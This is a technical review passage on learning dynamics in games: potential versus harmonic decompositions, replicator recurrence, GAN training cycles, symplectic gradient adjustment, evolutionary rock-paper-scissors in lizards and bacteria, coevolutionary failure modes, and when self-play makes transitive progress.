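The two methods also treat probabilities differently. Suppose two players each name 0 or 1 and receive their own number minus the other's. In Candogan and colleagues' terms, this is a potential game whose potential is the sum of the two numbers, and learners will both settle on 1. The Jacobian split treats the players' probabilities as if they could take any value, and it classifies the same game as Hamiltonian, as it does every two-player zero-sum game with a payoff table. The predicted circulation disappears once we require the probabilities to be non-negative and sum to one. Letcher and colleagues left open the problem of finding one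 approach that covers both settings.

### Recurrence in harmonic games

Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, partly closed this gap. They studied the replicator dynamics, in which each action's probability grows in proportion to itself and to the action's payoff minus the player's current average. These dynamics are the continuous-time form of exponential weights, a standard learning rule that makes an action exponentially more likely as its cumulative payoff rises.

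Their main result is that the replicator dynamics are Poincaré recurrent in every harmonic game. From almost every starting point that gives all actions some probability, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began infinitely many times. In the smallest games, such as those with two players and two actions each, the path is an exact loop. In potential games, the same dynamics converge to an equilibrium.

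The proof combines two facts. Under a suitable measure, the dynamics in a harmonic game preserve the volume of any region of starting points, so no region can shrink onto a resting point. The dynamics also conserve a function, much like H in the circling game. Its level sets are closed surfaces that keep play away from the edges, where some action's probability would reach zero. A flow that preserves volume and stays in a bounded region must keep returning close to almost every point it starts from.

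The phrase "a suitable measure of volume" needs explaining, because whether an update counts as a gradient depends partly on how we measure distance between strategies. A single player choosing between an action that pays 0 and one that pays 1 has only one payoff to maximise, yet the replicator equations for the two probabilities fail the symmetric-Jacobian test. Legacci and colleagues resolve this by measuring distance differently, so that a small change to a rare action's probability counts for more than the same change to a common one's. With this measure, the replicator dynamics in any game that has a potential are gradient ascent on that potential.

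Play can be recurrent even when every player does well individually, as measured by regret. A player's regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best fixed action would have earned against the same play by the others. Under exponential weights in continuous time, a player's total regret never exceeds the natural logarithm of its number of actions, which is about 1.1 for three actions, however long the game lasts. Each player therefore does nearly as well as its best fixed action in hindsight.

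The recurrence result applies to continuous time. With finite steps, ordinary exponential weights move away from the equilibrium in games like matching pennies, as gradient steps do in the circling game.

### Potentialness as a predictor

Most games are neither purely potential nor purely harmonic, and theory says much less about them. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, asked whether the proportions of the mixture predict how learning will turn out. They define a game's potentialness as

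P = ‖potential part‖ / (‖potential part‖ + ‖harmonic part‖)

where the size of each part is the square root of the sum of its squared gains over all links. P is 1 for a potential game and 0 for a harmonic one. For matching pennies with a bonus of b it comes to b/(b + 2), so a pure equilibrium appears when P passes 0.5.

Among standard games, the prisoner's dilemma scores 1 and matching pennies scores 0. The Shapley game, a three-action game known for making learners cycle, scores 0.36.

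For their main test, Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games for each combination of player and action numbers, drawing every payoff uniformly between 0 and 1. They grouped the games by potentialness and ran a discrete version of exponential weights on them for up to 2,000 steps. A run counted as converged if no player could improve its payoff by more than about one part in 100 million. Learning rarely converged in games with potentialness below 0.4 and mostly converged above 0.6. Average potentialness fell as games gained players or actions, so large random games tend to be in the range where learning is less likely to converge.

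This relationship holds on average but is a weaker guide to any particular game. The convergence rates cover only random games with a strict pure equilibrium, where any player who deviates ends up worse off. Learning rules of this family can be stable only at such equilibria, so they would not have converged in games without one. Starting each game from 25 random points gave the same average pattern, but games with similar potentialness differed widely in how often learning converged.

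Their experiments on auctions suggest that potentialness is largely a proxy for the existence of a pure equilibrium. The researchers split several auctions and contests into their potential and harmonic parts, then recombined the parts in varying proportions. In each case, learning began to converge at the threshold where a strict pure equilibrium appeared. This threshold differed from game to game, so no single value of P separates games where learning converges from games where it doesn't.

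The all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins, had the lowest potentialness of the economic games. When the bidders know each other's valuations, it has only a mixed equilibrium, and learning failed. When each bidder's valuation was private and could take two or four values, potentialness rose and learning found a pure equilibrium. First- and second-price auctions have identical harmonic parts, which suggests that their conflict comes from giving the whole prize to the highest bidder rather than from the payment rule. Tullock contests, which divide the prize in proportion to the bids, had higher potentialness.

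Computing potentialness requires listing every combination of the players' actions, so nobody can apply the measure directly to a pair of neural networks. The matrices involved also grow exponentially with the number of players. The larger games in the study had three players with 12 actions each or four players with seven.

### Why a GAN's losses don't track image quality

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the best-known example of circulating gradients in machine learning. The generator and the discriminator each have a loss that depends on the other's current state.

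A very small GAN reproduces the circling game exactly. Suppose the real data are always 0 and the generator outputs a single number y. The discriminator scores any number by multiplying it by a slope x, and it is trained to score real data higher than the generator's output. Its loss is the score of the fake minus the score of the real data, or xy − 0 = xy. The generator is trained to get a high score, so its loss is −xy.

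Suppose the generator's output is too high. The discriminator lowers its slope until it is negative, so that high numbers score badly. The generator then lowers its output, but the slope is still negative when the output reaches 0, so the output keeps falling below 0. Now the output is too low, so the discriminator raises its slope, and the process repeats in the other direction.

The generator's error is the size of y, and its loss is a poor guide to that error. The loss is zero when y = 0 and the output is perfect, but it is also zero when x = 0, where the output is furthest from the truth on the circle. The loss is zero there because a discriminator with zero slope gives every number the same score.

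The same ambiguity affects full-sized GANs. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the generator may have become perfect, or the discriminator may have learned nothing yet. A self-play win rate of one half is ambiguous for the same reason, since both scores compare two things that change together. Developers therefore turn to external measures of the generated images, such as the inception score. Letcher and colleagues consider these measures specific to one kind of data, of little help during training, and no substitute for looking at the samples.

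### Changing the updates to restore convergence

If no shared function exists, a developer can still change the update rule so that training settles. The most direct approach is to descend H, the squared length of the simultaneous gradient, since H is zero wherever every player's gradient is zero. In the circling game, this leads straight to the equilibrium. It is unsafe in general because a gradient is also zero at a maximum. When all players share one loss, descending H can take them to the point where that loss is highest.

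Symplectic gradient adjustment, the method that Balduzzi, Letcher and their co-authors proposed, uses only the rotating part of the Jacobian. It replaces ξ with

ξ + λAᵀξ

where λ sets the strength of the correction. In a potential game A is zero and nothing changes. In the circling game Aᵀξ is (x, y), so the correction pulls both players towards the equilibrium. With λ = 1, the adjusted gradient is (x + y, y − x), which is exactly the simultaneous gradient of the convergent game with the extra terms x²/2 and y²/2. At η = 0.1 the squared distance now falls by 18% a step, where it used to grow by 1%.

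The adjustment restores convergence, and the dynamics now have a Lyapunov function, but the players still have no shared objective. The vector (x + y, y − x) is still not the gradient of any function, and the two players' losses are still opposites.

Optimistic updates are simpler and need no second derivatives. Each player takes its usual step and then adds the latest change in its gradient, as a guess at how the gradient will change next:

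w_new = w − ηξ_now − η(ξ_now − ξ_previous)

Here w stands for all the players' parameters together. In the circling game with η = 0.1, the squared distance soon falls by about 1% a step, nearly the same rate at which it grows under the plain method. After 100 steps the distance itself is about 0.61 times its starting value.

Letcher and colleagues compared the optimistic method with symplectic gradient adjustment on a game like the circling game, stopping each run after 250 steps. The optimistic method needed fewer steps at its best learning rates, but symplectic gradient adjustment converged over a much wider range of rates. The optimistic method was slower at every learning rate on two four-player games. Legacci and colleagues, summarising earlier work on zero-sum games, report that optimistic exponential weights converge quickly when players observe the payoffs of all their actions exactly,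 and diverge when they don't. Symplectic gradient adjustment needs second derivatives, which are hard to estimate in reinforcement learning.

Letcher and colleagues tested the adjustment on GANs using small synthetic datasets. In one experiment, the data formed 16 clusters in a four-by-four grid. With ordinary training, the generator produced only some of the clusters, a failure called mode collapse, and later switched between them, which the researchers compare to the cycles of the circling game. With the adjustment, it learned all 16. In another experiment, the data varied equally in 75 independent directions. An ordinary GAN learned the variation in one direction and almost none in the other 74, while the adjusted GAN learned all 75 approximately, with variances between 0.6 and 1.5 against a true value of 1. The differences are large, but neither experiment used images, and the researchers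 chose the learning rates for the cluster experiment by inspecting the results.

In theory, the adjusted method converges to a stable fixed point if training starts close enough to one and both λ and the step size are small enough. At a stable fixed point, ξ is zero, J is invertible and J's symmetric part S has no negative eigenvalues. Such a point need not be an equilibrium. If the losses are x³ + xy and −xy, then (0, 0) is a stable fixed point, although the player who controls x could lower its loss by making x slightly negative. The 2018 paper used a stricter definition, under which every stable fixed point is at least a local equilibrium.

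Too strong a correction can make the method converge to a point where each player's loss is at its highest with respect to that player's own number. Suppose the losses are −εx²/2 − xy and −εy²/2 + xy for some small positive ε. Then (0, 0) is such a point. Ordinary gradient descent moves away from it, but the adjusted method converges to it when λ is greater than ε. Letcher and colleagues reduce this risk by using a test at each step to decide whether to add or subtract the correction.

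Even when the method works as intended, it may move a player in a direction that raises that player's own loss. Letcher and colleagues accept this for GANs, where the two networks are only a means of producing good samples. But they don't think converging is always the right goal. Some exploration methods set two learning objectives against each other so that an agent keeps seeking new experiences, and the agent would stop exploring if the two reached a fixed point.

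## Selection when fitness depends on who else is present

A type's fitness, or rate of reproduction, is frequency-dependent when it depends on how common the other types are. *Evolutionary Games* explains that a type that spreads may then change the make-up of the population until other types do better. This can undermine the common picture of natural selection as a climb up a fixed landscape, in which a population moves towards the types with the highest fitness. Biologists therefore have their own version of the question about training, which is whether selection increases any single function and, if so, which one.

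### The replicator equation

Suppose a very large population contains several types, offspring have the same type as their parent, and individuals meet at random. The standard model of selection is the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is type i's share of the population, and dx_i/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The type's fitness is f_i, and f̄ is the mean fitness of the population, with each type weighted by its share. The bracket is positive for types that do better than average, so those types spread. It is multiplied by x_i because a type with more members produces more offspring. A type that is absent stays absent, since the equation has no mutation.

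The same equation, called the replicator dynamics, describes a learner if we replace the shares with the probabilities of its actions. In harmonic games, the players' probabilities keep returning close to their starting values.

If each type's fitness is constant, mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness in the population. Suppose 90% of the population has fitness 1 and 10% has fitness 2. Mean fitness is 1.1, so the fitter type's share grows at rate 0.1 × (2 − 1.1) = 0.09, and the other type's share shrinks at the same rate. Mean fitness therefore rises at rate 0.09, which equals the variance. Mean fitness stops rising only when all the surviving types are equally fit.

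Mean fitness can also rise when fitness depends on who else is present. Let a_ij be the payoff to type i when it meets type j, and let a type's fitness be its average payoff. If the payoff matrix is symmetric (a_ij = a_ji), both individuals in any meeting earn the same payoff. A type that spreads because it earns more than average therefore benefits the individuals it meets equally, and mean fitness rises at a rate of twice the variance in fitness.

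In both cases, selection is gradient ascent on mean fitness (or on half of it, when the matrix is symmetric), but only if we measure distance with the Shahshahani metric, as Legacci and colleagues do. This metric defines the squared length of a small change as the sum of (change in x_i)²/x_i over all types, which gives extra weight to changes in rare types. Raising a share from 1% to 2% covers about seven times the distance of raising one from 50% to 51%. Of all small changes of a given length, the one given by the replicator equation raises mean fitness the most.

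### Hawks and doves

John Maynard Smith's Hawk-Dove game shows how selection can lower mean fitness. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2. Hawks fight for it, while doves retreat from hawks and share with other doves. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or suffer an injury worth −4, so each earns (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. The table gives the payoff to the animal in the row.

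| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If hawks make up a share p of the population, a hawk earns 2 − 3p on average and a dove earns 1 − p. The difference is 1 − 2p, so hawks spread when they are less than half the population and decline when they are more than half.

| Hawk share p | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Mean payoff | p − p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
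| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If a few hawks appear in a population of doves, selection carries the population to half hawks, and the mean payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. A population that starts with nearly all hawks also ends at half hawks, but its mean payoff rises from −1 to 0.5. Selection can therefore raise or lower the mean payoff, but it consistently raises p − p², where p is the fraction of hawks. The slope of p − p² is 1 − 2p, which is the hawk's payoff advantage over the dove.

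We can derive the function p − p² from the payoffs. Every payoff is the sum of a bonus of 2 for meeting a dove and a penalty of 1 for meeting one's own type. Hawks and doves receive the bonus equally often, so it doesn't affect which type spreads. The penalty alone is a symmetric game, and selection raises that game's average payoff, 2(p − p²) − 1, from −1 to −0.5. Meanwhile, the average bonus falls from 2 to 1 because there are fewer doves to meet. The bonus is like the dummy terms in the prisoner's dilemma, which affect the players' welfare but not their choices.

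### From two strategies to three

Every game with two strategies in one population has a function of this kind. Let d(p) be the first strategy's payoff minus the second's when the first has share p, and let F(p) be the integral of d from 0 to p. Selection increases p when d is positive and decreases it when d is negative. Since d is the slope of F, F rises in both cases. In Hawk-Dove, d is 1 − 2p and F is p − p².

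The argument works because the population can only move back and forth along a line. Matching pennies also has two strategies per player, but it needs one population of matchers and another of their opponents. Its state therefore takes two numbers to describe and can move in a loop.

Three strategies in one population also leave two numbers free, and a function whose slopes match the payoff differences exists only if

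a_12 + a_23 + a_31 = a_21 + a_32 + a_13

This is the integrability condition. In rock-paper-scissors, with the strategies numbered in that order, the left side is the sum of the three losses, −3, and the right side is the sum of the three wins, 3.

As in the two-player game, this rules out a function because the gains around a loop don't sum to zero. If a population moves from all rock to all paper, then to all scissors and back to all rock, the function would have to rise by 1 at each stage, because the incoming strategy always earns 1 more than the one it replaces. In any three-strategy game, the total rise around this loop is half the difference between the two sides of the condition.

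With more strategies, the condition must hold for every set of three. This gives (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent equations for n strategies, or 36 for ten. A game that satisfies them all can be split, as Hawk-Dove was, into a symmetric game and a term that depends only on the opponent.

A game that fails the condition may still have an objective in the progress sense. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores w and a loss scores −1. The two sides of the condition are then −3 and 3w, so it fails for every positive w. The candidate objective is the product of the three types' shares, which is highest when the shares are equal. If w is greater than 1, the replicator equation raises this product from any starting point that includes all three types, and the population spirals in towards equal shares. If w equals 1, the product stays constant and the population follows a closed loop. If w is less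 than 1, the product falls and the population spirals outwards, with each type in turn becoming very rare.

### Cycles in lizards and bacteria

Sinervo and Lively described a natural rock-paper-scissors game in 1996, which Hilbe (2025) uses as the first example in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*. Male side-blotched lizards have one of three throat colours. Orange males are very aggressive and defend large territories, while blue males are less aggressive and defend smaller ones. Yellow males have no territory, but they look like receptive females and sneak matings on other males' territories. Sinervo and Lively estimated the heritability of throat colour at 0.96, and Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) identified its genetic basis in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*.

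Sinervo and Lively followed the lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in California from 1990 to 1995, with 62 to 127 males a year from 1991. They estimated a male's fitness by counting the females that lived only on his home range and adding his share of the females whose ranges overlapped those of several males. They then measured how much his fitness changed with each neighbour of a given colour.

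| Which colour has the advantage | Effect of each neighbour |
|---|---|
| Orange over blue | Blue males lost exclusive access to 0.11 females per orange neighbour (1992); orange males gained exclusive access to 1.10 per blue neighbour (1993) |
| Yellow over orange | Yellow males gained 0.23 exclusive and 0.54 shared females per orange neighbour (1992); orange males lost 0.55 shared females per yellow neighbour (1995) |
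| Blue over yellow | Blue males gained 0.25 shared females per yellow neighbour |

The population changed in the order expected from these advantages. Blue was common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

The evidence is better for the separate advantages than for a lasting cycle, because the study covers only one full cycle at one site. Some of the estimates also rest on few encounters. In 1993, for example, each blue neighbour apparently gained an orange male 1.10 females, but orange males had only 0.09 blue neighbours on average. Sinervo and Lively's mathematical model also predicted oscillations, but they had estimated its parameters from field data, so this is weaker support than a prediction made in advance.

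Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues tested a similar game in the laboratory in 2002, using three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain produces a toxin called colicin, the second is killed by it, and the third is resistant. Resisting the toxin slows growth, and producing it slows growth more. The producer therefore kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer. In liquid culture, the resistant strain's growth over 24 hours, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 1.91 times the producer's but 0.59 times the sensitive strain's.

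The researchers grew the three strains together in three environments, with three replicates of each. In shaken flasks, the bacteria mixed freely. On the "static" plates, bacteria interacted mainly with their neighbours. Each day, the researchers pressed the plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet to preserve the spatial pattern. On the "mixed" plates, they pressed the old plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

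All three strains remained abundant on the static plates for the whole week, or about 66 generations. In the flasks and on the mixed plates, the sensitive strain and the producer fell below detectable levels, leaving only the resistant strain. Since the mixed plates gave the same result as the flasks, the mixing, not the liquid, must have caused the loss. Photographs of the static plates showed patches of the resistant strain advancing on the producer and patches of the producer advancing on the sensitive strain. The sensitive and resistant strains looked alike, so the researchers couldn't see the sensitive strain advancing on the resistant one. They inferred that it did because the sensitive strain didn't steadily decline. They stopped after a week because the sensitive strain had begun to produce resistant mutants.

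The resistant strain survived in the flasks because the producer killed the sensitive strain before it could outgrow the resistant one. Its survival doesn't mean that it was the best of the three. The outcome depended on the order of events and on which strains could reach each other, and a ranking of the strains includes neither. The replicator equation also leaves out extinction by chance, because it describes an infinite population in which a rare type can always recover.

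### Measuring progress in coevolutionary algorithms

Computer scientists encountered frequency-dependent fitness when they began using evolution as a design method. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores them, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. The score normally comes from a fixed function, but in a coevolutionary algorithm it comes from contests against other evolving candidates, such as pursuers against evaders.

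Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of these scores over time "effectively meaningless", because each generation faces different opponents. A self-play win rate has the same weakness.

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way around this in 1995, while evolving neural networks to control simulated pursuers and evaders. After a run, the researcher plays the best individual from each generation against the best opponent from the same generation and from every earlier one. The results are shown as a grid of shaded squares called a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". If evolution has made steady progress, individuals beat older opponents by wider margins and the shading changes smoothly. If evolution has cycled, individuals beat recent opponents but lose to some older ones, and the plot shows diagonal bands. Playing saved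 checkpoints against each other applies the same idea to self-play.

Real plots are harder to read. Of the 22 published plots Cartlidge and Bullock examined, eight showed smooth progress, four showed no progress, and ten showed an irregular patchwork, which they call tartan. None had regular bands. To find out what produces each pattern, they evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players, with each player's genes setting its probabilities of choosing the three moves. With this simple encoding, the populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and diagonal bands appeared once the researchers had blurred the image to remove noise. In further studies, both irregular cycles and random drift, in which strategies change without selection, produced tartan plots, so a researcher can't tell from a tartan plot which of the two happened.

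This ambiguity weakens some of the evidence that coevolution usually cycles. Simione and Nolfi (2019) describe cycling, in which populations repeatedly abandon and rediscover similar strategies, as the most common outcome of competitive experiments. One of the studies they cite for this is Nolfi and Floreano (1998), which Cartlidge and Bullock list among the studies that used tartan plots as evidence of cycling.

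Simione and Nolfi distinguish progress against current competitors, past competitors and new ones. A designer wants all three, but even a smooth CIAO plot can show only the first two. A population may beat all its ancestors' opponents and still lose to a strategy that never appeared in the run. In their assessment, competitive experiments up to 2019 had not shown long-term progress against new competitors.

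### Watson and Pollack's number games

A failure is hard to diagnose when nobody knows how good the evolved designs are. In fields such as robotics, objective fitness is difficult or even impossible to calculate, according to *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014). In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) therefore studied games in which the right answer is obvious. In the simplest game, each individual is a number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. That number is the individual's objective fitness. Its subjective fitness, which is the only one the algorithm uses, is how well it does against a sample of opponents.

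Noble's *Co-evolutionary Design II* describes an experiment in which two populations of 25 evolved against each other, with each individual playing 15 members of the other population. Both populations reached the maximum. The researchers then changed the conditions and found three ways for coevolution to fail.

The first failure, disengagement, appeared when each individual played only one opponent. Its score was a single win or loss, which gave selection little information. If every member of one population beats every member of the other, scores within each population are identical and selection has no effect on either. The populations periodically got into this state and stopped driving each other's improvement. This happened even though the game is transitive, since a higher number always beats a lower one.

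Overspecialisation appeared when each individual had ten numbers instead of one, and the number on which two opponents differed most decided the contest. With three numbers, for example, (10, 3, 3) beats (6, 6, 6) because they differ most on the first number, where it leads by 4, even though its total is lower, at 16 against 18. The populations improved on a few numbers at a time and never produced good all-rounders.

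For the third failure, relativism, Watson and Pollack reversed the rule, so that the number on which two opponents were most similar decided the contest. This makes cycles possible even with two numbers. Take A = (2, 8), B = (6, 7) and C = (3, 5). A beats B and B beats C on the second number, but C beats A on the first. C also beats A despite having a lower total, 8 against 10. In the experiments, selection sometimes lowered objective fitness because individuals won more contests by becoming worse. Noble emphasises that this was not random drift.

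Noble describes possible remedies for some of these problems, such as rewarding opponents for distinguishing between stronger and weaker individuals rather than for beating as many as possible. He reports that John Cartlidge reduced disengagement in simulations by softening the reward for beating everyone. To address relativism, Noble and Watson tried replacing the single score with a separate measure for each opponent. Their algorithm kept a strategy unless another did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. It outperformed a standard coevolutionary algorithm at evolving strategies for Texas Hold'em poker. In rock-paper-scissors, this rule would keep all three actions, because each does better than the others against some opponent.

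## Transitive and cyclic contests: when beating yourself is progress

A coevolutionary algorithm scores each candidate against a sample of its rivals. Self-play uses only one rival, the agent's own latest version, and counts any agent that beats it as an improvement. Whether such improvements accumulate depends on the contest, and Balduzzi and colleagues developed a framework for working out when they do.

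### Whole agents as strategies

The framework treats each trained agent as a single strategy. Let W be the set of agents a network can represent, one for each setting of its weights. A functional-form game is a function φ(v, w) that gives the result of agent v against agent w and satisfies φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). The result can be an average points margin, the probability of winning minus one half, or the logarithm of the odds of winning. Since W depends on the network, two developers who train different networks to play chess have different functional-form games. The framework excludes GANs because a generator and a discriminator can't swap places.

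Fixing the opponent w turns φ into an ordinary objective for v. Each round of self-play fixes w at the current agent, then uses gradients, reinforcement learning or evolution to search for an agent that beats it. The assumption that the new agent will also beat all the earlier ones holds in only some games.

### Three strengths of transitivity

The assumption holds most simply in an additive game, where every agent has a rating f and the result is the difference in ratings:

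φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Balduzzi and colleagues use the term "transitive game" only for this case. The gradient of φ with respect to v is ∇f(v) for every opponent, so self-play has no advantage over training against a fixed opponent.

In a monotonic game, the result is an increasing function σ of the rating difference:

φ(v, w) = σ(f(v) − f(w))

The Elo model of win probabilities has this form. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case, and they multiply under the Elo model, so A beats C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If we measure results as the win probability minus one half, they are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40, which is not additive because 0.25 + 0.25 is 0.50. Measured as log odds, the results are additive, so the same contest can be additive on one scale and only monotonic on another.

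In a monotonic game, the same agent is best against every opponent, but some opponents give a stronger training gradient than others. The gradient is ∇f(v) multiplied by the slope of σ, so the choice of opponent changes its size but not its direction. In the Elo model, this slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of winning. That product is 0.25 in an even match, about 0.01 when the agent wins 99% of the time, and about 0.001 when it wins 99.9% of the time, which makes the gradient about 25 and 250 times weaker than in an even match. In self-play p is always one half, so the slope stays at its maximum as the agent improves. This is why self-play does better than training against a fixed weak opponent.

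Ordinal transitivity, the weakest of the three conditions, requires only that if v beats w and w beats u, then v beats u, so the "beats" relation has no cycles. Suppose A beats both B and C by an average of 3 points, and B beats C by 12. This game is ordinally transitive but not monotonic, because A's equal margins over B and C would require B and C to have equal ratings, and then B could not beat C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) study a family of three-player contests with this pattern in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*.

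In this game, training against a fixed opponent can produce the wrong agent. B does best against C, winning by 12 points while A wins by only 3, but B loses to A. Self-play starting from C avoids this mistake because it moves to B and then to A, which beats B and which no agent beats. In any game with ordinal transitivity, each new agent beats all its predecessors, although its margins over some of them may shrink.

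Vadori and Savani (2023) prove in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* that a finite game without ties is ordinally transitive if and only if each agent can have a score such that one agent beats another exactly when its score is higher. This score rises at every successful round of self-play, so self-play has an objective in the progress sense. The score is weaker than an ordinal potential because it need not predict which of two agents does better against a third. For example, a player who faces C and switches from A to B gains 9 points, even though B has a lower score than A.

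A game can have a best agent without being ordinally transitive. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) proves that a finite symmetric zero-sum game has an unbeaten strategy unless every strategy loses to some other. It gives the example of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that beats the other three. Self-play may still miss this action. Paper and the fourth action both earn 1 against rock, so a learner facing rock has no reason to prefer the fourth action and can go on cycling through the original three.

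### Which zero-sum contests have an exact potential

An exact potential is a much stronger requirement, and a symmetric zero-sum game meets it only in the additive case. Suppose the first player chooses v and receives φ(v, w), the second chooses w and receives −φ(v, w), and the game has an exact potential Φ.

When the first player switches, Φ changes by as much as φ does. The difference between Φ and φ therefore doesn't depend on v, and we can write

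Φ(v, w) = φ(v, w) + a(w)

When the second player switches, Φ changes by as much as −φ does, so the sum of Φ and φ doesn't depend on w:

Φ(v, w) = −φ(v, w) + b(v)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives φ(v, w) = ½b(v) − ½a(w). The payoff has separated into one term for each player. An agent always ties with itself, so φ(v, v) = 0, which means that a and b are the same function. If we call half of this function f, we get

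φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) and Φ(v, w) = f(v) + f(w)

The converse also holds, because f(v) + f(w) is an exact potential for any additive game. Duersch and colleagues prove the same equivalence and conclude that each player's best action is best against every action the opponent can take.

Two high jumpers who score the difference between their heights are playing a game of this kind. Each should jump as high as possible, whatever the other does. A symmetric zero-sum contest between two separate learners therefore has an objective in the gradient sense only when neither learner needs to take account of the other. Congestion games have exact potentials even though each player's best choice depends on what the others do, but they are not zero-sum.

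Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, reach a matching result from a more general starting point. They treat two games as equivalent if they differ only in dummy terms, and ask which games are equivalent both to a zero-sum game and to a game where all players receive the same payoff. Every potential game meets the second condition. A two-player game meets both exactly when each player's payoff is the sum of one term that depends only on their own choice and one that depends only on their opponent's. If such a game has finitely many strategies and finitely many equilibria, each player has a strictly dominant strategy, which is better than all their others whatever the opponent does.

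Hwang and Rey-Bellet give the prisoner's dilemma as an example, though it qualifies only if defecting gains the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector. Suppose both players get 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. Each player's payoff is then 1 for defecting plus 3 if the other cooperates. Replacing the second term with a loss of 1 when the other defects makes the game zero-sum, while a gain of 1 instead gives both players the same payoff in every outcome. In all three versions, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

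The conclusion about dominant strategies doesn't extend to larger games. Hwang and Rey-Bellet consider a standard model of competing firms in which the price falls in proportion to total output. They show that the model is equivalent to both kinds of game when there are at least three firms. Each firm's best output still depends on how much the others produce, so no firm has a dominant strategy.

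### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game to show how self-play fails when a contest isn't transitive. An agent is a point in a disc, with coordinates (v₁, v₂), and the result is

φ(v, w) = v₂w₁ − v₁w₂

For two agents on a circle of radius 1, this is the sine of the angle by which v is ahead of w, measured anticlockwise. An agent therefore beats every agent less than half a turn behind it and loses to every agent less than half a turn ahead.

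Suppose self-play starts with agent 0 on the circle and moves 10 degrees anticlockwise each time. Every new agent beats the previous one by sin 10°, or about 0.17, but later agents get very different results against agent 0.

| Agent | Angle ahead of agent 0 | Result against the previous agent | Result against agent 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 90° | 0.17 | 1 |
| 18 | 180° | 0.17 | 0 |
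| 27 | 270° | 0.17 | −1 |
| 35 | 350° | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 36 | 360° | 0.17 | 0 |

Agent 9 beats agent 0 by the largest possible margin, agent 18 ties with it, and agent 27 loses to it by the largest possible margin. Agent 36 is identical to agent 0. If the results were additive, 36 wins of 0.17 would have put agent 36 ahead of agent 0 by 6.25. Agents 0, 12 and 24, which are a third of a turn apart, form a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

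Self-play by gradient steps follows the same route. The gradient of φ with respect to v, evaluated against a copy of the agent, is (−v₂, v₁), which is perpendicular to the line from the centre to the agent. The agent therefore moves as in the circling game, except that one learner controls both coordinates instead of two learners controlling one each, and it never gets closer to the centre. The game still has an objective in the target sense, because the agent at the centre ties with everyone.

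The disc game also shows that self-play can follow the gradient of an objective that doesn't measure strength. The vector (−v₂, v₁) is not the gradient of any function on the disc. But if the agent must stay on the circle and its only parameter is its angle, self-play increases the angle at a constant rate, which is gradient ascent on the angle. The angle keeps rising forever, even though the agent returns to the same behaviour every 360 degrees.

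### Why recent checkpoints look ordered

Playing saved checkpoints against each other reveals the cycle only if the checkpoints are far enough apart. Agents 0 to 17 span 170 degrees, so each of them beats every earlier one, and a developer who stopped there would find no cycle. Bertrand and colleagues prove that if a band stretched around all the agents in a disc-game population encloses the centre, some cycle passes through every agent, and that if the centre lies outside the band, the population is ordinally transitive.

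The ladder's one warning sign of a cycle is that the margin over agent 0 peaks at agent 9 and then falls. But a shrinking margin doesn't prove there is a cycle, since margins can also shrink in an ordinally transitive game. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that loses to all the others in a sample may still belong to a cycle that the sample hasn't captured.

Similar agents tend to form a transitive ranking in almost any smooth game. Cebra and Strang (2024) study populations clustered around a single point in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*. Close to that point, φ is approximately a difference of ratings plus a small remainder, and only the remainder can produce cycles. Each time the spread of the population halves, the squared size of the transitive part falls by a factor of about 4, and that of the cyclic part by a factor of at least about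 16. The probability that the population contains any cycle tends to zero as the spread shrinks.

If agents are spaced 10 degrees apart on the circle of the disc game, each beats the one before it by 0.174, and the third beats the first by 0.342, about 1.5% less than the sum of the two wins. With steps of 1 degree, the shortfall is about 0.015%. Neighbouring agents therefore follow the additive rule almost exactly, even though the disc game is purely cyclic. This makes wins over recent checkpoints weak evidence that training is making overall progress.

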